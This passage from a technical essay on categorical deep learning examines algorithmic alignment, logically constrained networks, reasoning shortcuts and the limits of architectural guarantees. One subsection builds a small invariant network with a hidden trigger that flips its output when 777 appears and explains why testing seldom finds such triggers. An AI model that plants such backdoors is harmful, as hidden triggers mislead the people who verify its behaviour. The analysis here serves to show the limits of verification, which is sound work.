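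The cell can be any function. The step h + 0.5s is readable because a person chose it, but a trained cell with hundreds of numbers in its state satisfies the same equations without being readable. The choice of nonlinearity also remains unexplained, because the equations place no condition on what is inside the cell.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

If the wiring matches a known algorithm, however, the cell may have something simple to learn. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call this algorithmic alignment. Suppose a network contains n learned modules, and that replacing them with functions f₁, …, fₙ would make the network carry out the algorithm. If C(fᵢ) is the number of examples a module needs to learn fᵢ to a given accuracy, the network aligns with the algorithm at level M when

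n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ) ≤ M

A small M means that every piece is easy to learn. For example, the Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source to each point u of a graph by repeating the update

d(u) ← minᵥ [d(v) + cost(v, u)]

A graph network already passes information between nodes repeatedly, so its modules need to learn only an addition and a minimum, while a network without this structure must learn the whole loop.

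Xu and colleagues prove that better alignment lowers a bound on the number of examples needed. The proof assumes that engineers train the modules one after another with the correct intermediate answers, which they do not have in practice, whereas the experiments used ordinary training. One task was to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable of a set of treasures. An unstructured network was right 9% of the time and a Deep Sets network 96%. Another task was to identify the colours of the two treasures furthest apart. Deep Sets was right 21% of the time and graph networks more than 90%. Every network had fitted its training examples perfectly, so the gaps reflect how well each generalised.

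On a shortest-path game with unknown costs, a graph network with seven rounds of messages scored 95% and one with four rounds scored 94%, although the textbook algorithm needs seven. Xu and colleagues explain the similar scores by saying that the four-round network aligns with a faster version of Bellman–Ford. They may be right, but then high accuracy is not enough to identify which algorithm a trained network is carrying out.

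Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, used category theory to turn alignment into a design method. They describe both graph networks and algorithms such as Bellman–Ford with one three-stage diagram: copy the inputs to wherever a calculation needs them, combine them into messages, and gather the messages at their destinations. Bellman–Ford combines by addition and gathers by taking the minimum, while a graph network uses learned functions on vectors.

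A common design for graph networks updates edges as well as nodes and sends each message to both. The diagram revealed a fault in this design, because its last stage has to be a function, which cannot send one message to two places. Dudzik and Veličković therefore gave the edges separate messages, one for every triple of nodes, so that the update for a pair (u, v) could depend on every intermediate node w. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, uses intermediate nodes in the same way.

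They trained both designs on tasks from CLRS, a benchmark of textbook algorithms. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) identifies two difficulties with it: its 30 algorithms differ greatly in structure, and its test inputs are much larger than its training inputs. The table gives the scores on those larger inputs.

| Algorithm | Shared messages | Separate triple messages |
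|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 59.58% | 68.53% |
| Insertion sort | 15.39% | 24.67% |
| Matrix chain order | 67.64% | 70.79% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 53.03% | 54.56% |
| Maximum subarray | 8.33% | 9.06% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 7.46% | 9.00% |
| Average | 35.24% | 39.43% |

A smaller version of the new network averaged 36.23%, still above the larger version of the old one, so extra width does not explain the gain. In a further run on 27 tasks, the average rose from 35.03% to 39.08% on algorithms that work mainly with edges and from 35.37% to 36.33% on the others. The gain was larger on the edge-based algorithms, as the theory predicts. The better-suited wiring also made Floyd–Warshall, the algorithm that motivated the triples, easier to learn, but the network still scored only 9% on it.

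Dudzik and colleagues then considered timing. In a standard graph network every node sends messages in every round, whereas in many algorithms only a few nodes have anything new to send, and the rest must learn to do nothing. They looked for conditions under which the timing of messages would not affect the result. Suppose a message m changes a node's state from s to m·s and makes the node send out δₘ(s). If n·m stands for receiving m and then n, the condition is

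δₙ.ₘ(s) = δₙ(m·s) + δₘ(s)

together with the requirement that an empty message sends nothing out. Mathematicians call such a rule a 1-cocycle. Carrying in ordinary addition is an example. If a digit is 8, adding 5 leaves 3 and carries 1, and then adding 9 leaves 2 and carries 1. Adding 14 at once also leaves 2, and carries 2. The paper proves that a node's output is independent of how its incoming messages are grouped exactly when its rule is a 1-cocycle. The 2024 position paper later showed that 1-cocycles are a kind of lax homomorphism, which places them in the same theory as recurrent networks.

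Dudzik and colleagues trained three networks, each satisfying more of these timing conditions than the last, on all 30 CLRS tasks, with six runs of each. The overall ranking matched the theory, but they report the scores only in a chart. The best-performing network satisfies the strictest condition only approximately. An exact version would have used maximums in its message function, which provide little gradient for training, so they used a smooth approximation instead.

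### New designs or new descriptions

Recurrent and recursive networks existed long before categorical deep learning derived them, and the 2024 position paper does not train any networks. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) calls the approach "typically descriptive" and instead offers a procedure for deriving networks from logical specifications. Other work has extended the formalism to transformers in *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) and towards software in *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026).

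Gavranović anticipated the objection in the thesis, which presents its framework as "not merely descriptive, but prescriptive", meaning that programmers can implement it directly in a sufficiently expressive language. That is useful, but it does not answer the objection, because programmers can also implement a new description of an old network. The position paper goes further and predicts that Para will inform the design of new architectures.

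The triple messages are better evidence for that expectation, and they predate the position paper, which Dudzik and Veličković also co-wrote. A designer might have found them by copying Floyd–Warshall's update, without any category theory. Still, the diagram showed a specific fault and led to a repair that improved the scores. The idea also lasted, and *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) lists a network called Triplet-GMPNN among those with a perfect published score on depth-first search.

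Scores on the benchmark have since risen by far more than the few points that the triples added. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, a single learned block averages 97.20% across all 30 tasks on graphs of 64 nodes. The block is applied eight times on every task except depth-first search, which needs more repetitions and on which it scores 79.62%. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) nevertheless says that results in this field "remain architecture-specific and tied to particular algorithmic paradigms".

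Some of the best results come from restricting the repeated step as well as the wiring. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes a design by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova in which each node has a limited set of discrete states and a separate part of the network handles continuous numbers. This design makes no errors on several graph algorithms, even on inputs unlike those in training. The same paper cites Klindt's finding that networks trained to add real numbers can fit their training data without learning addition, which shows why the step needs attention.

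## Building logical laws into a network

Gavranović and colleagues hoped that designers would one day specify the arguments a network can use. Logan Nye's 2025 paper *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* is the most direct attempt to derive such a network from their framework. Nye replaces the monads of symmetry groups with monads of logical theories and writes that this makes logical violations "mathematically impossible".

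### Logic as a category

The construction starts from a Lawvere theory, a category that represents a set of operations and their laws. William Lawvere introduced these theories in 1963. The objects of the category are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, where n stands for a list of n inputs. An arrow from n to 1 is an operation with n inputs, and an arrow from n to m is a list of m such operations. In the theory of Boolean logic, whose values are true and false, AND and OR are arrows from 2 to 1, and NOT is an arrow from 1 to 1.

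Laws are equations between arrows. One of De Morgan's laws, for example, is

NOT(x AND y) = (NOT x) OR (NOT y)

In the category, this means applying AND and then NOT is the same arrow as applying NOT to each input and then OR. Every formula in two variables is an arrow from 2 to 1, and two formulas are the same arrow if the laws make them equivalent. The infinitely many formulas in two variables therefore give only 16 arrows, one for each truth table.

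A model of the theory is a functor that respects products. It assigns a set D to the object 1, the set of lists of n elements of D to the object n, and a function to each arrow. Because a functor preserves composition, these functions satisfy every law of the theory. If D contains just true and false, the usual truth tables give a model. If D contains all the subsets of some set, intersection, union and complement also give a model.

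Each Lawvere theory has a monad, which connects it to the earlier derivations. The monad sends a set X of variables to the set of all formulas in those variables, with equivalent formulas counted as one. Its unit treats a variable as a formula, and its multiplication substitutes formulas for the variables in another formula. An algebra for this monad evaluates formulas consistently, so the algebras are exactly the theory's models.

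### From axioms to layers

Nye goes from a logical theory to a network in three steps. The theory must have finitely many connectives and axioms, which excludes full first-order logic. The first step is to form every expression that the connectives allow and treat as the same any that the axioms make equal, which gives the Lawvere theory.

The next step assigns each connective a differentiable function with weights, which is an arrow of Para, and turns each axiom into an equation between weights. For example, suppose a soft AND gate multiplies its inputs by w₁ and w₂ before combining them. Since x AND y equals y AND x, w₁ must equal w₂, as in the two-sensor network.

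In the last step, each function becomes a layer, and the layers are connected to match the structure of a formula. In the distributive law, A AND (B OR C) = (A AND B) OR (A AND C), the two AND gates on the right share their weights with each other and with the AND gate on the left.

Gradient descent cannot work with truth tables, because their outputs jump between 0 and 1. Nye therefore uses smooth gates that accept any numbers from 0 to 1:

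AND(x, y) = σ(β(x + y − 1.5))

OR(x, y) = σ(β(x + y − 0.5))

NOT(x) = σ(β(1 − 2x))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β controls how steeply each gate switches. With β = 10, AND(1, 1) is σ(5), about 0.993, and AND(1, 0) is σ(−5), about 0.007. Nye proves that on true-or-false inputs the AND gate's error is at most 1/(1 + e^(β/2)), so increasing β brings the gate arbitrarily close to the truth table.

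### Between true and false

De Morgan's law is a good test of the guarantee because its two sides use different gates. The results below are for β = 10.

| Inputs (x, y) | NOT(x AND y) | (NOT x) OR (NOT y) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 0.500 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.981 |

The law holds almost exactly for the inputs (1, 1), but not for (0.75, 0.75). There, x + y − 1.5 is zero, so the AND gate gives 0.5, and NOT(x AND y) is also 0.5. NOT(0.75) is about 0.007, so NOT x OR NOT y is about 0.008. Raising β pushes this smaller value towards 0 but leaves the other at exactly 0.5, so the gap grows towards 0.5.

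The inputs (0.7, 0.7) are worse still, since one side is nearly true and the other nearly false. The gap between the two sides tends to 1 as β grows. The same happens whenever both inputs are above 0.5 and their sum is below 1.5, which covers an eighth of all possible pairs.

None of this contradicts Nye's theorems, which bound the error only for inputs that are exactly true or false. Even there, the bound weakens as formulas get deeper. For a law whose two sides have depth d, Nye gives the bound C(β√2/4)ᵈe^(−αβ), where C is an unspecified constant and α is at least 0.5 for propositional logic. If C = 1, α = 0.5, β = 10 and d = 4, the bound is 1.05, which is useless for numbers between 0 and 1. With β = 20 it falls to 0.11. (The factor β√2/4 is also too small for the NOT gate, whose slope reaches β/2.)

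The restriction matters because a learned perception module rarely outputs exactly 0 or 1. A network that looks at a photograph might give 0.7 for "pedestrian". If it is completely unsure about two facts A and B, it gives 0.5 for each. Exclusive or, written XOR, is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, and there are two standard formulas for it:

(A OR B) AND NOT(A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B)

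These two formulas are the same arrow in the Lawvere theory. In Nye's gates with β = 10 and both inputs at 0.5, the upper formula gives 0.993 and the lower one 0.008. The inputs are completely uncertain, but the output is nearly certain, and its value depends on how the designer wrote the formula. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in fuzzy logic, another way of extending logic to degrees of truth, where equivalent rules can turn into different functions. Systems that compute with probabilities avoid this problem, though exact calculation can require a lot of computation.

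Better gates could shrink the gaps, but no continuous gates can remove them all. Any continuous NOT gate from the interval [0, 1] to itself leaves some value c unchanged; for Nye's gate, c is 0.5. The laws of Boolean logic require c AND c to equal c, and c AND NOT c to be false. Since NOT c equals c, c must be false. The same argument with OR shows that c must be true. It cannot be both, so the laws cannot all hold at c.

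### What the theorems establish

In Nye's paper, a network is "structurally logical" if its layers implement the connectives of a theory, are wired without loops, and have weights that satisfy the equations derived from the axioms. By Nye's correspondence theorem, the construction produces every such network in exactly one way, apart from changes of weights that don't affect its behaviour.

This result adds little to the definition. A model of a Lawvere theory in Para is a choice of function for each connective that satisfies the equations, and the definition of "structurally logical" requires the same thing. The proof translates a network's layers into a model and a model back into layers, then shows that the two translations are inverses. The result confirms that the categorical language fits logical laws, much as the proposition about group actions did for equivariance.

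The abstract goes further, and claims that "every logically constrained network" arises from the construction. But consider the small network

max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

This network computes a XOR b exactly on true-or-false inputs: 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (1, 1). But it has no AND, OR or NOT gates, so it is not structurally logical. The theorem does not cover networks like this one.

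Nye requires the equation for the distributive law to hold "for all inputs". If every axiom of Boolean logic must hold in this way, the argument about c shows that no continuous gates qualify, so the theorem covers no networks in the one case that the paper works out. If the equations need to hold only for true-or-false inputs, Nye's own gates satisfy them only approximately. At (1, 1), the two sides of De Morgan's law still differ by 0.007.

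Another theorem establishes that these networks can compute exactly the functions definable in the chosen logic. Nye accepts that this gives up the flexibility of ordinary networks and defends it as a deliberate trade. Nye calls the networks "specialized reasoners", and the restriction works like strict typing in a programming language, which rejects some programs to exclude a class of errors. Nye adds that the restriction stops a network from learning "spurious, logically-invalid correlations".

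The comparison with typing is fair, but the claim about correlations is much too strong. AND, OR and NOT can express every truth table, so a suitably wired network with three true-or-false inputs can compute any of the 256 possible functions. "If there is a ruler in the photograph, the mole is cancerous" is a bad medical rule but a well-formed formula. The AND gate is commutative, but a network that contains it can still treat its inputs differently, as A AND NOT B does.

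Nye could more reasonably claim a smaller advantage for the construction. Its wiring is a formula, so a person can read off how the output depends on the inputs. If the inputs also have known meanings and values close to true or false, the construction provides a readable mechanism as well as a structural guarantee.

It is less clear what such a network would learn. The designer supplies the formula, and β is the only adjustable number in the published gates. These networks only evaluate a formula, which Nye distinguishes from the harder problem of finding truth values that satisfy it. For versions with more weights, Nye proposes a form of gradient descent that stays on the surface of permitted weights. Each step removes the part of the gradient that would break an equation, moves a short distance, and then returns to the surface. However, Nye reports no training run and leaves to future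 work both scaling this method and connecting the networks to vision or language models. The symbols would have to get their meaning from that connection.

### Correct answers from the wrong concepts

Suppose a perception network reads two handwritten bits, A and B, and a logic layer outputs A XOR B. Engineers usually train such a system on images and correct outputs, without labels for the individual bits. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 then gives the same outputs as one that reads them correctly, because flipping both bits leaves their XOR unchanged. Its logic layer works perfectly and its training error is zero, even though each symbol means the opposite of its name.

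Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut. They define it as a way of reading the concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Write k for the logical rule, c for the true concepts and α for a relabelling of them. The relabelling goes undetected if

k(α(c)) = k(c)

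for every combination c in the training data. When α is reversible, as the flip is, this is the equation for invariance, with α in place of a rotation or a shift. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) makes the connection explicit by treating sets of interchangeable meanings as the orbits of a symmetry, an orbit being everything that the symmetry can turn a given item into. In geometric deep learning a designer builds in an invariance because the difference it hides does not matter. In a reasoning shortcut, the hidden difference is the meaning of the symbols.

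The equation also lets us count shortcuts in advance. Two bits have four combinations, two for each value of their XOR. If the network can relabel each combination freely, it can read each of the four as either combination with the same XOR. This gives 2⁴ = 16 relabellings that keep every XOR correct, only one of which is the intended reading. If the network must read each bit separately, with the same weights for both, only the intended reading and the one that flips both bits remain. Replacing XOR with the sum A + B rules out the flip, because flipping both bits would turn a sum of 0 into a sum of 2.

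Marconato and colleagues tested how often shortcuts occur in three established systems that combine networks with logic. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the concepts, the Semantic Loss penalises a network for outputs that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic. The label was the XOR of three bits in one test and the sum of two handwritten digits in another. The training data contained every combination, and the researchers collected 30 nearly perfect runs of each system. The networks learned a shortcut in all the XOR runs and in between 83% and 100% of the addition runs.

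When the researchers made each concept depend only on its own part of the input, the figure fell to zero in every case. In the addition task, a network that reads both digits together can swap them without changing the sum. Reading each digit separately with the same weights prevents this, and pairs of identical digits then determine how the network reads each digit, since two 4s must sum to 8. Here the logic alone did not give the symbols their intended meanings, but adding the kind of weight sharing that categorical deep learning derives did.

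This success depended on the data. In a harder version of the addition task, the networks trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could then read even digits as odd ones and still get the sums right. For example, reading 4 and 8 as 5 and 7 still gives 12. All the networks read the digits separately. The table gives their average scores out of 100, over ten runs, for the sums and for the individual digits. The last two columns show the effect of combining three remedies: supplying some of the correct digits, encouraging the network to use all ten digits, and requiring it to reconstruct the image.

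| System | Sums | Digits | Sums, with remedies | Digits, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

A digit score near zero is much worse than guessing. These networks mislabeled almost every digit, but their scores for the sums barely showed it. No single remedy worked reliably. For instance, DeepProbLog scored 0.1 when it was supplied with correct digits but without the other two remedies.

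The problem also appears in driving scenes. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to choose actions such as stopping or turning from photographs described by 21 concepts. It scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Also training it on the correct concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

A car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights can confuse the two and still stop correctly. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians. Formal verification does not catch this confusion. A correct proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is true covers only whatever that symbol has come to detect, which could be red lights.

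Nye's networks would have the same problem if engineers attached a perception module and trained it only on final answers. The ambiguity comes from the rule and the data. Implementing XOR more faithfully would not remove it, because XOR gives the same output when both inputs are flipped.

### Fixing the meanings

One remedy is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. In another experiment by Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog scored zero on digits when it learned only sums and 37.6 when it learned only products. It scored 99.8 when it learned both together, because few misreadings of the digits give both the right sum and the right product. Finding a second task that removes the ambiguity of the first is difficult.

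The network in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a handful of labelled examples. It represents each concept by the average of its examples and classifies a new image by its distance from these averages. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score on the even-and-odd addition task rose from 4% to 96%. On another synthetic task it rose from 25% to 94%. The paper's theoretical result on the number of shortcuts assumes that images of different concepts form separate clusters, which is easier to achieve for digits than for street scenes. Marconato and colleagues' survey lists neither this method nor direct supervision of concepts as removing every shortcut on the driving data.

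Engineers can also check the rules before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an algorithm that decides whether a set of rules permits only the intended meanings. Suppose four images show 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and the rules say only that the outer two sum to 3 and the inner two sum to 3. If each image must receive a different digit, eight readings satisfy the rules. Adding the rule that the second image is a 1 leaves two. (The paper gives four, which is the number if digits may repeat.)

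When the algorithm finds unintended readings, a companion procedure eliminates them all by adding at most one rule for each. But a rule such as "the second image is a 1" is a human label in logical form, so the meaning still comes from a person. The check can also be slow. Takemura and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every set of rules unless P = NP.

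If some ambiguity remains, a network's confidence can at least reflect it. The survey describes a method called bears, which trains several perception networks, encourages them to find different shortcuts, and averages their outputs. The networks agree only on concepts that the task determines, so the average is confident about those and uncertain about the rest.

Representing this uncertainty correctly requires more than a separate probability for each symbol. Given images of a 1 and a 0 in the XOR task, the network should assign probability 0.5 to the reading (1, 0) and 0.5 to (0, 1). If it can output only one probability for each bit, it must output 0.5 for both, which also allows (0, 0) and (1, 1) and makes the wrong label as likely as the right one. Nye's two formulas for XOR gave 0.993 and 0.008 when both inputs were 0.5.

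## What the theorems rule out and what they leave open

Nye proved that a network of logical gates can compute exactly the functions definable in its logic, which in Boolean logic include every truth table. Mathematicians have proved similar theorems about networks with built-in symmetry, so a symmetric design need not exclude any function that a symmetric task might require. However, if an architecture can compute harmful functions as well as harmless ones, its structure cannot guarantee harmlessness.

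### Every invariant function is within reach

The original result, the universal approximation theorem, has nothing to do with symmetry. It concerns a network with one hidden layer of n units:

c₁σ(l₁(x) + h₁) + … + cₙσ(lₙ(x) + hₙ)

Here each lᵢ(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs, cᵢ and hᵢ are weights, and σ is any fixed continuous function that is not a polynomial. For any continuous function, bounded range of inputs and tolerance ε, a network with enough units has some setting of the weights that keeps it within ε of the function over the whole range.

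*Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) extends this to invariant functions with a short argument. Let f be a continuous function that a finite group G leaves unchanged. If we enlarge the range of inputs to include every transformed version of each input, some ordinary network f₁ stays within ε of f on that range, although f₁ need not be invariant. Averaging f₁(g·x) over all g in G gives an invariant function. Because f(g·x) = f(x), the error of this function at x is the average of the errors of f₁ at the points g·x, so it is also at most ε.

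The mole network in the first section is an average of this kind, over four quarter turns. With a suitable inner network, it can approximate any continuous scoring rule that gives an image the same score after a quarter turn, whether the rule depends on the edge of the mole or on the ruler beside it.

Averaging over all reorderings soon becomes impractical, since ten items have 3,628,800 of them. Networks with the symmetry built into their layers can approximate the same functions without averaging. Maron, Fetaya and colleagues proved this in *On the Universality of Invariant Networks* (2019) for every group of reorderings, provided the hidden layers can be large enough. For shifts, Yarotsky proved that idealised convolutional networks can approximate a transformation of signals if and only if it is continuous and commutes with shifts, which describes exactly what the architecture guarantees.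 Yarotsky also considers networks with pooling, a step that coarsens the data, which return a few numbers instead of another signal. These can approximate every continuous function, including those whose output changes when the signal is shifted.

Structure alone cannot guarantee a property P if the architecture can approximate every continuous invariant function and some such function, along with every function within some distance ε of it, lacks P. For some setting of the weights, the network computes a function within ε of that one, and so lacks P.

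The word "clearly" is needed because an architecture can guarantee a property that some functions only narrowly lack. For example, a network that uses max(0, z) always has a graph made of flat pieces. The function x² does not, but functions made of flat pieces can come as close to it as we like on any bounded range. An architecture can also guarantee how a network behaves beyond every bounded range, where the theorems do not apply. The output of a network that uses max(0, z), for instance, eventually follows a straight line as its input moves off in any fixed direction. Neither guarantee helps much in judging whether a network is safe.

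The theorems also allow the network to grow as the tolerance shrinks, and they do not establish which weights training will find. A network of fixed size can compute far fewer functions, and training may strongly favour the harmless ones. But relying on either of these requires evidence about size or training, which the symmetry alone does not provide.

### A sum that changes sign

Consider a function that adds up a set of whole numbers but reverses the sign of the answer if the set contains 777. It ignores order, so permutation invariance does not exclude it. A small invariant network can even compute it exactly. Suppose the sets have at most ten members, all between 0 and 1,000. For each member x, the network computes

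b(x) = max(0, x − 776) − 2·max(0, x − 777) + max(0, x − 778)

which is 1 when x is 777 and 0 for every other whole number. Let S be the sum of the members and T the sum of the values b(x). The output is

S − 2·max(0, S − 10,000·(1 − T))

Without 777, T is 0 and S is below 10,000, so the second term vanishes and the output is S. With 777, T is 1 and the output is S − 2S = −S. The set {3, 5} gives 8, while {3, 5, 777} gives −785 in whatever order the network receives the numbers. (If the inputs can be any real numbers, the function that reverses its sign only at exactly 777 is not continuous. The network's output instead changes continuously between 776 and 778.)

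Testing every reordering of every test set would reveal no violation of the invariance. Testing random sets of ten numbers would reveal the reversal fairly soon, since about 1% of them contain 777. If the trigger were a pair of numbers, such as 404 and 777, only about one random set in 11,000 would contain it. Training on data that never include the trigger would neither favor nor discourage the reversal.

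Anyone who reads the formula for b(x) can see the trigger. In a trained network with hundreds of channels, the same behaviour could be spread over many weights, and the proof of invariance would hold even if no one had found the trigger.

### When an architecture falls short

Many practical networks cannot approximate every function with the right symmetry. The functions they compute are therefore guaranteed to have properties beyond that symmetry, but these extra properties are often unwanted.

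The proof by Maron and colleagues needs hidden layers that hold one number for every list of d positions, which is nᵈ numbers per channel for n items. In the worst case, their construction uses d = n(n − 1)/2. They also proved that a universal network for the group of reorderings made up of an even number of swaps needs d to be at least (n − 2)/2. With 20 items, d is at least 9, which means at least 512 billion numbers per channel.

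A network whose layers use one number per position may be unable to compute some functions that have the intended symmetry. Suppose a designer wants a network on four items to be invariant to even reorderings only. Even reorderings can move any ordered pair of distinct positions to any other, so each layer has the same two weights as a layer for all reorderings. Swapping two items therefore doesn't change the network's output either. So the network cannot compute the product of the six differences (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₃)…(x₃ − x₄). Even reorderings leave this product unchanged, but a single swap reverses its sign. For example, it is 12 for (1, 2, 3, 4) and −12 for (2, 1, 3, 4).

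Graph networks are similarly unable to distinguish some inputs. The Weisfeiler–Leman test compares two graphs by giving every node the same label and then repeatedly updating each label according to the labels of the node's neighbours. Every node has two neighbours in both a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles, so all the labels stay equal and the test cannot tell the graphs apart. A standard graph network cannot either, so it always gives the same answer for a ring of six atoms as for two rings of three, which is a defect in chemistry. According to results collected in *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (2025), graph networks can approximate any continuous invariant function that gives equal values to graphs the test cannot tell apart, so the argument from universality still applies to those functions.

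### Laws that go beyond symmetry

Categorical deep learning covers many laws that do not come from symmetry groups, and these might have given stronger guarantees. Mašulović (2026), in *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*, used coalgebras to prove a universal approximation theorem for some of these laws. In this setting, a coalgebra α sends an input to the list of all its transformed versions. For example, if the transformation swaps two pixels, α sends (3, 5) to the list containing (3, 5) and (5, 3).

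An ordinary network f can be turned into a homomorphism by applying it to each version of the input and combining the results with a map γ. For a group, γ undoes each transformation and averages the results. For example, suppose the group swaps two coordinates and f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁², x₂). At (3, 5), f gives (9, 5). At the swapped input (5, 3), it gives (25, 3), which becomes (3, 25) when swapped back. The average is (6, 15). Starting from (5, 3) instead gives (15, 6), so swapping the input swaps the output, as equivariance requires.

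The theorem states that networks with one hidden layer, repaired in this way, can approximate every continuous homomorphism. It has several conditions:

- the inputs and outputs are finite-dimensional vectors, and the coalgebras on them are linear maps;
- the endofunctor acts linearly and continuously on functions, and sends linear maps to linear maps;
- the input coalgebra is compatible with carrying out one operation after another;
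- a linear γ exists for the outputs that recovers each vector from the list of its versions and is compatible with the operations;
- the range of inputs is compact, which here means closed and bounded, and the operations never lead out of it.

None of these requires the operations to be reversible. For example, overwriting the first number with the second satisfies them. If f gives (a, b) at (x₁, x₂) and (c, d) at (x₂, x₂), one suitable γ turns f into the function that returns (a − b − c + 2d, d) there. Overwriting the first entry of this output gives (d, d). Overwriting the input first also gives (d, d), because the two inputs are then equal, so a = c and b = d. Universality therefore holds for at least one operation that destroys information, and so does the argument about guarantees.

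The linearity condition excludes the Mealy machines described earlier. Their endofunctor applies f to the next state and leaves the machine's output unchanged, so doubling f does not double the result. Recurrent networks need a separate argument.

Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, proves a theorem about networks that obey consistency laws defined by groups, ordered sets, graphs or sheaves. A sheaf assigns data to regions or cells and relates the data on neighbouring ones. For a network that labels land use in satellite images, such a law can require that labelling a picture of the whole country and then cropping it to one county gives the same result as cropping first and then labelling. Nothing outside the county can then affect the county's labels. But under the theorem's conditions, the networks can approximate every continuous labelling that obeys the law, including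 labellings that are wrong.

The conditions are that the arrows carry enough information to distinguish any two inputs, that a layer can concentrate on any single arrow, and that a map like γ exists. The definition of a network is also broad. A layer can be any suitable family of functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, whether or not those functions can be trained. The theorem therefore establishes less about trainable networks than its name suggests. Maruyama writes that models of this kind offer "interpretability through explicit compositional structure", but that structure, though explicit, does not show how the network labels a county.

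### Folds and what they can store

Folds look more restrictive, because many functions on lists are not folds. Gibbons, Hutton and Altenkirch (2001), in *When is a function a fold or an unfold?*, give an exact test. A function h on lists is a fold if and only if

h(s) = h(t) implies h(Cons(a, s)) = h(Cons(a, t))

for every entry a and all lists s and t. In other words, if h does not distinguish two lists, it must not distinguish them after the same entry is put in front of both. The average fails this test. The lists [2, 4] and [3] both average 3, but putting 6 in front gives averages of 4 and 4.5. The table adds two examples from Gibbons and colleagues, who call a tree balanced if all its leaves are at the same depth.

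| Function | Inputs with equal values | Values after the same addition | State that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | [2, 4] and [3]: both 3 | 6 in front: 4 and 4.5 | sum and count |
| Sum, rounded down | [0.3] and [0.6]: both 0 | 0.5 in front: 0 and 1 | exact sum |
| Is the tree balanced? | balanced trees of depth 1 and 2: both yes | joined to a balanced tree of depth 1: yes and no | depth and balance |

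A network whose only memory is the current average cannot keep that average correct, whatever its weights, but a slightly larger state removes this limit. A fold can compute the pair (sum, count) by starting at (0, 0) and, for each entry a, adding a to the sum and 1 to the count. A final read-out then divides the sum by the count. The lists [2, 4] and [3] both average 3, but their pairs are (6, 2) and (3, 1), so the larger state distinguishes them.

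The same remedy works for every function on lists. Gibbons and colleagues note that a function is a fold whenever the original list can be recovered from its output. The state can therefore store the whole list, and the read-out can compute anything from it. A single number can serve as the state if it can be as large as necessary. For lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, the state s can start at 1 and become 1000s + a at each entry a, taken from last to first. The list [2, 4] is then stored as 1,004,002, and its entries can be read off three digits at a time. With an unbounded state and an unrestricted read-out, the fold equations exclude no function on lists.

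If the entries are not negative, the sum that reverses its sign is a fold that needs no read-out. Its state is one number, which is negative once 777 has appeared. Each step adds the entry to the state's absolute value and keeps the sign, except that 777 makes the sign negative.

Gibbons and colleagues prove only that a suitable step exists. Their proof uses the axiom of choice and does not show how to compute the step or how a network could learn it. A trained network also makes small errors at every step, and these can accumulate over a long list. Both are practical obstacles to computing a given function, harmful or not, but neither guarantees that the network will not compute it.

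### Stronger guarantees at a price

A defender of built-in structure can accept all this and still argue that designers should restrict the architecture further, for example by giving the state a small number of possible values. If the state has k values and there are m possible entries, the step is a table with k × m rows, and a program can check every row. Such a machine can still react to 777, because remembering whether a number has appeared takes only two states, but an inspector can find the reaction by reading the table. However, a machine with 256 states cannot count past 255 entries, so it cannot average long lists exactly. The state of an ordinary recurrent network might hold 512 numbers of 16 bits each, which allows 2⁸¹⁹² values, far too many to check one by one.

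Another way is to restrict the functions. If every weight that multiplies a signal is zero or positive, and σ never decreases, then raising an input can never lower the output. This rules out the reversal, where the output falls from 784 for {3, 5, 776} to −785 for {3, 5, 777}. However, the network can no longer compute the contrast |x₁ − x₂|, which falls when the smaller number rises, and its output might still jump upwards when any number reaches 777. An invariant linear layer with one output is even more restricted. It computes w(x₁ + … + xₙ) + b, so w and b describe it fully, but it cannot find the largest input.

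These restrictions provide guarantees, and for some tasks it may be acceptable to lose the functions they exclude. To use one, a designer has to know which restriction excludes the danger and be confident that the task does not need the functions it excludes.

### From symmetric behaviour to symmetric layers

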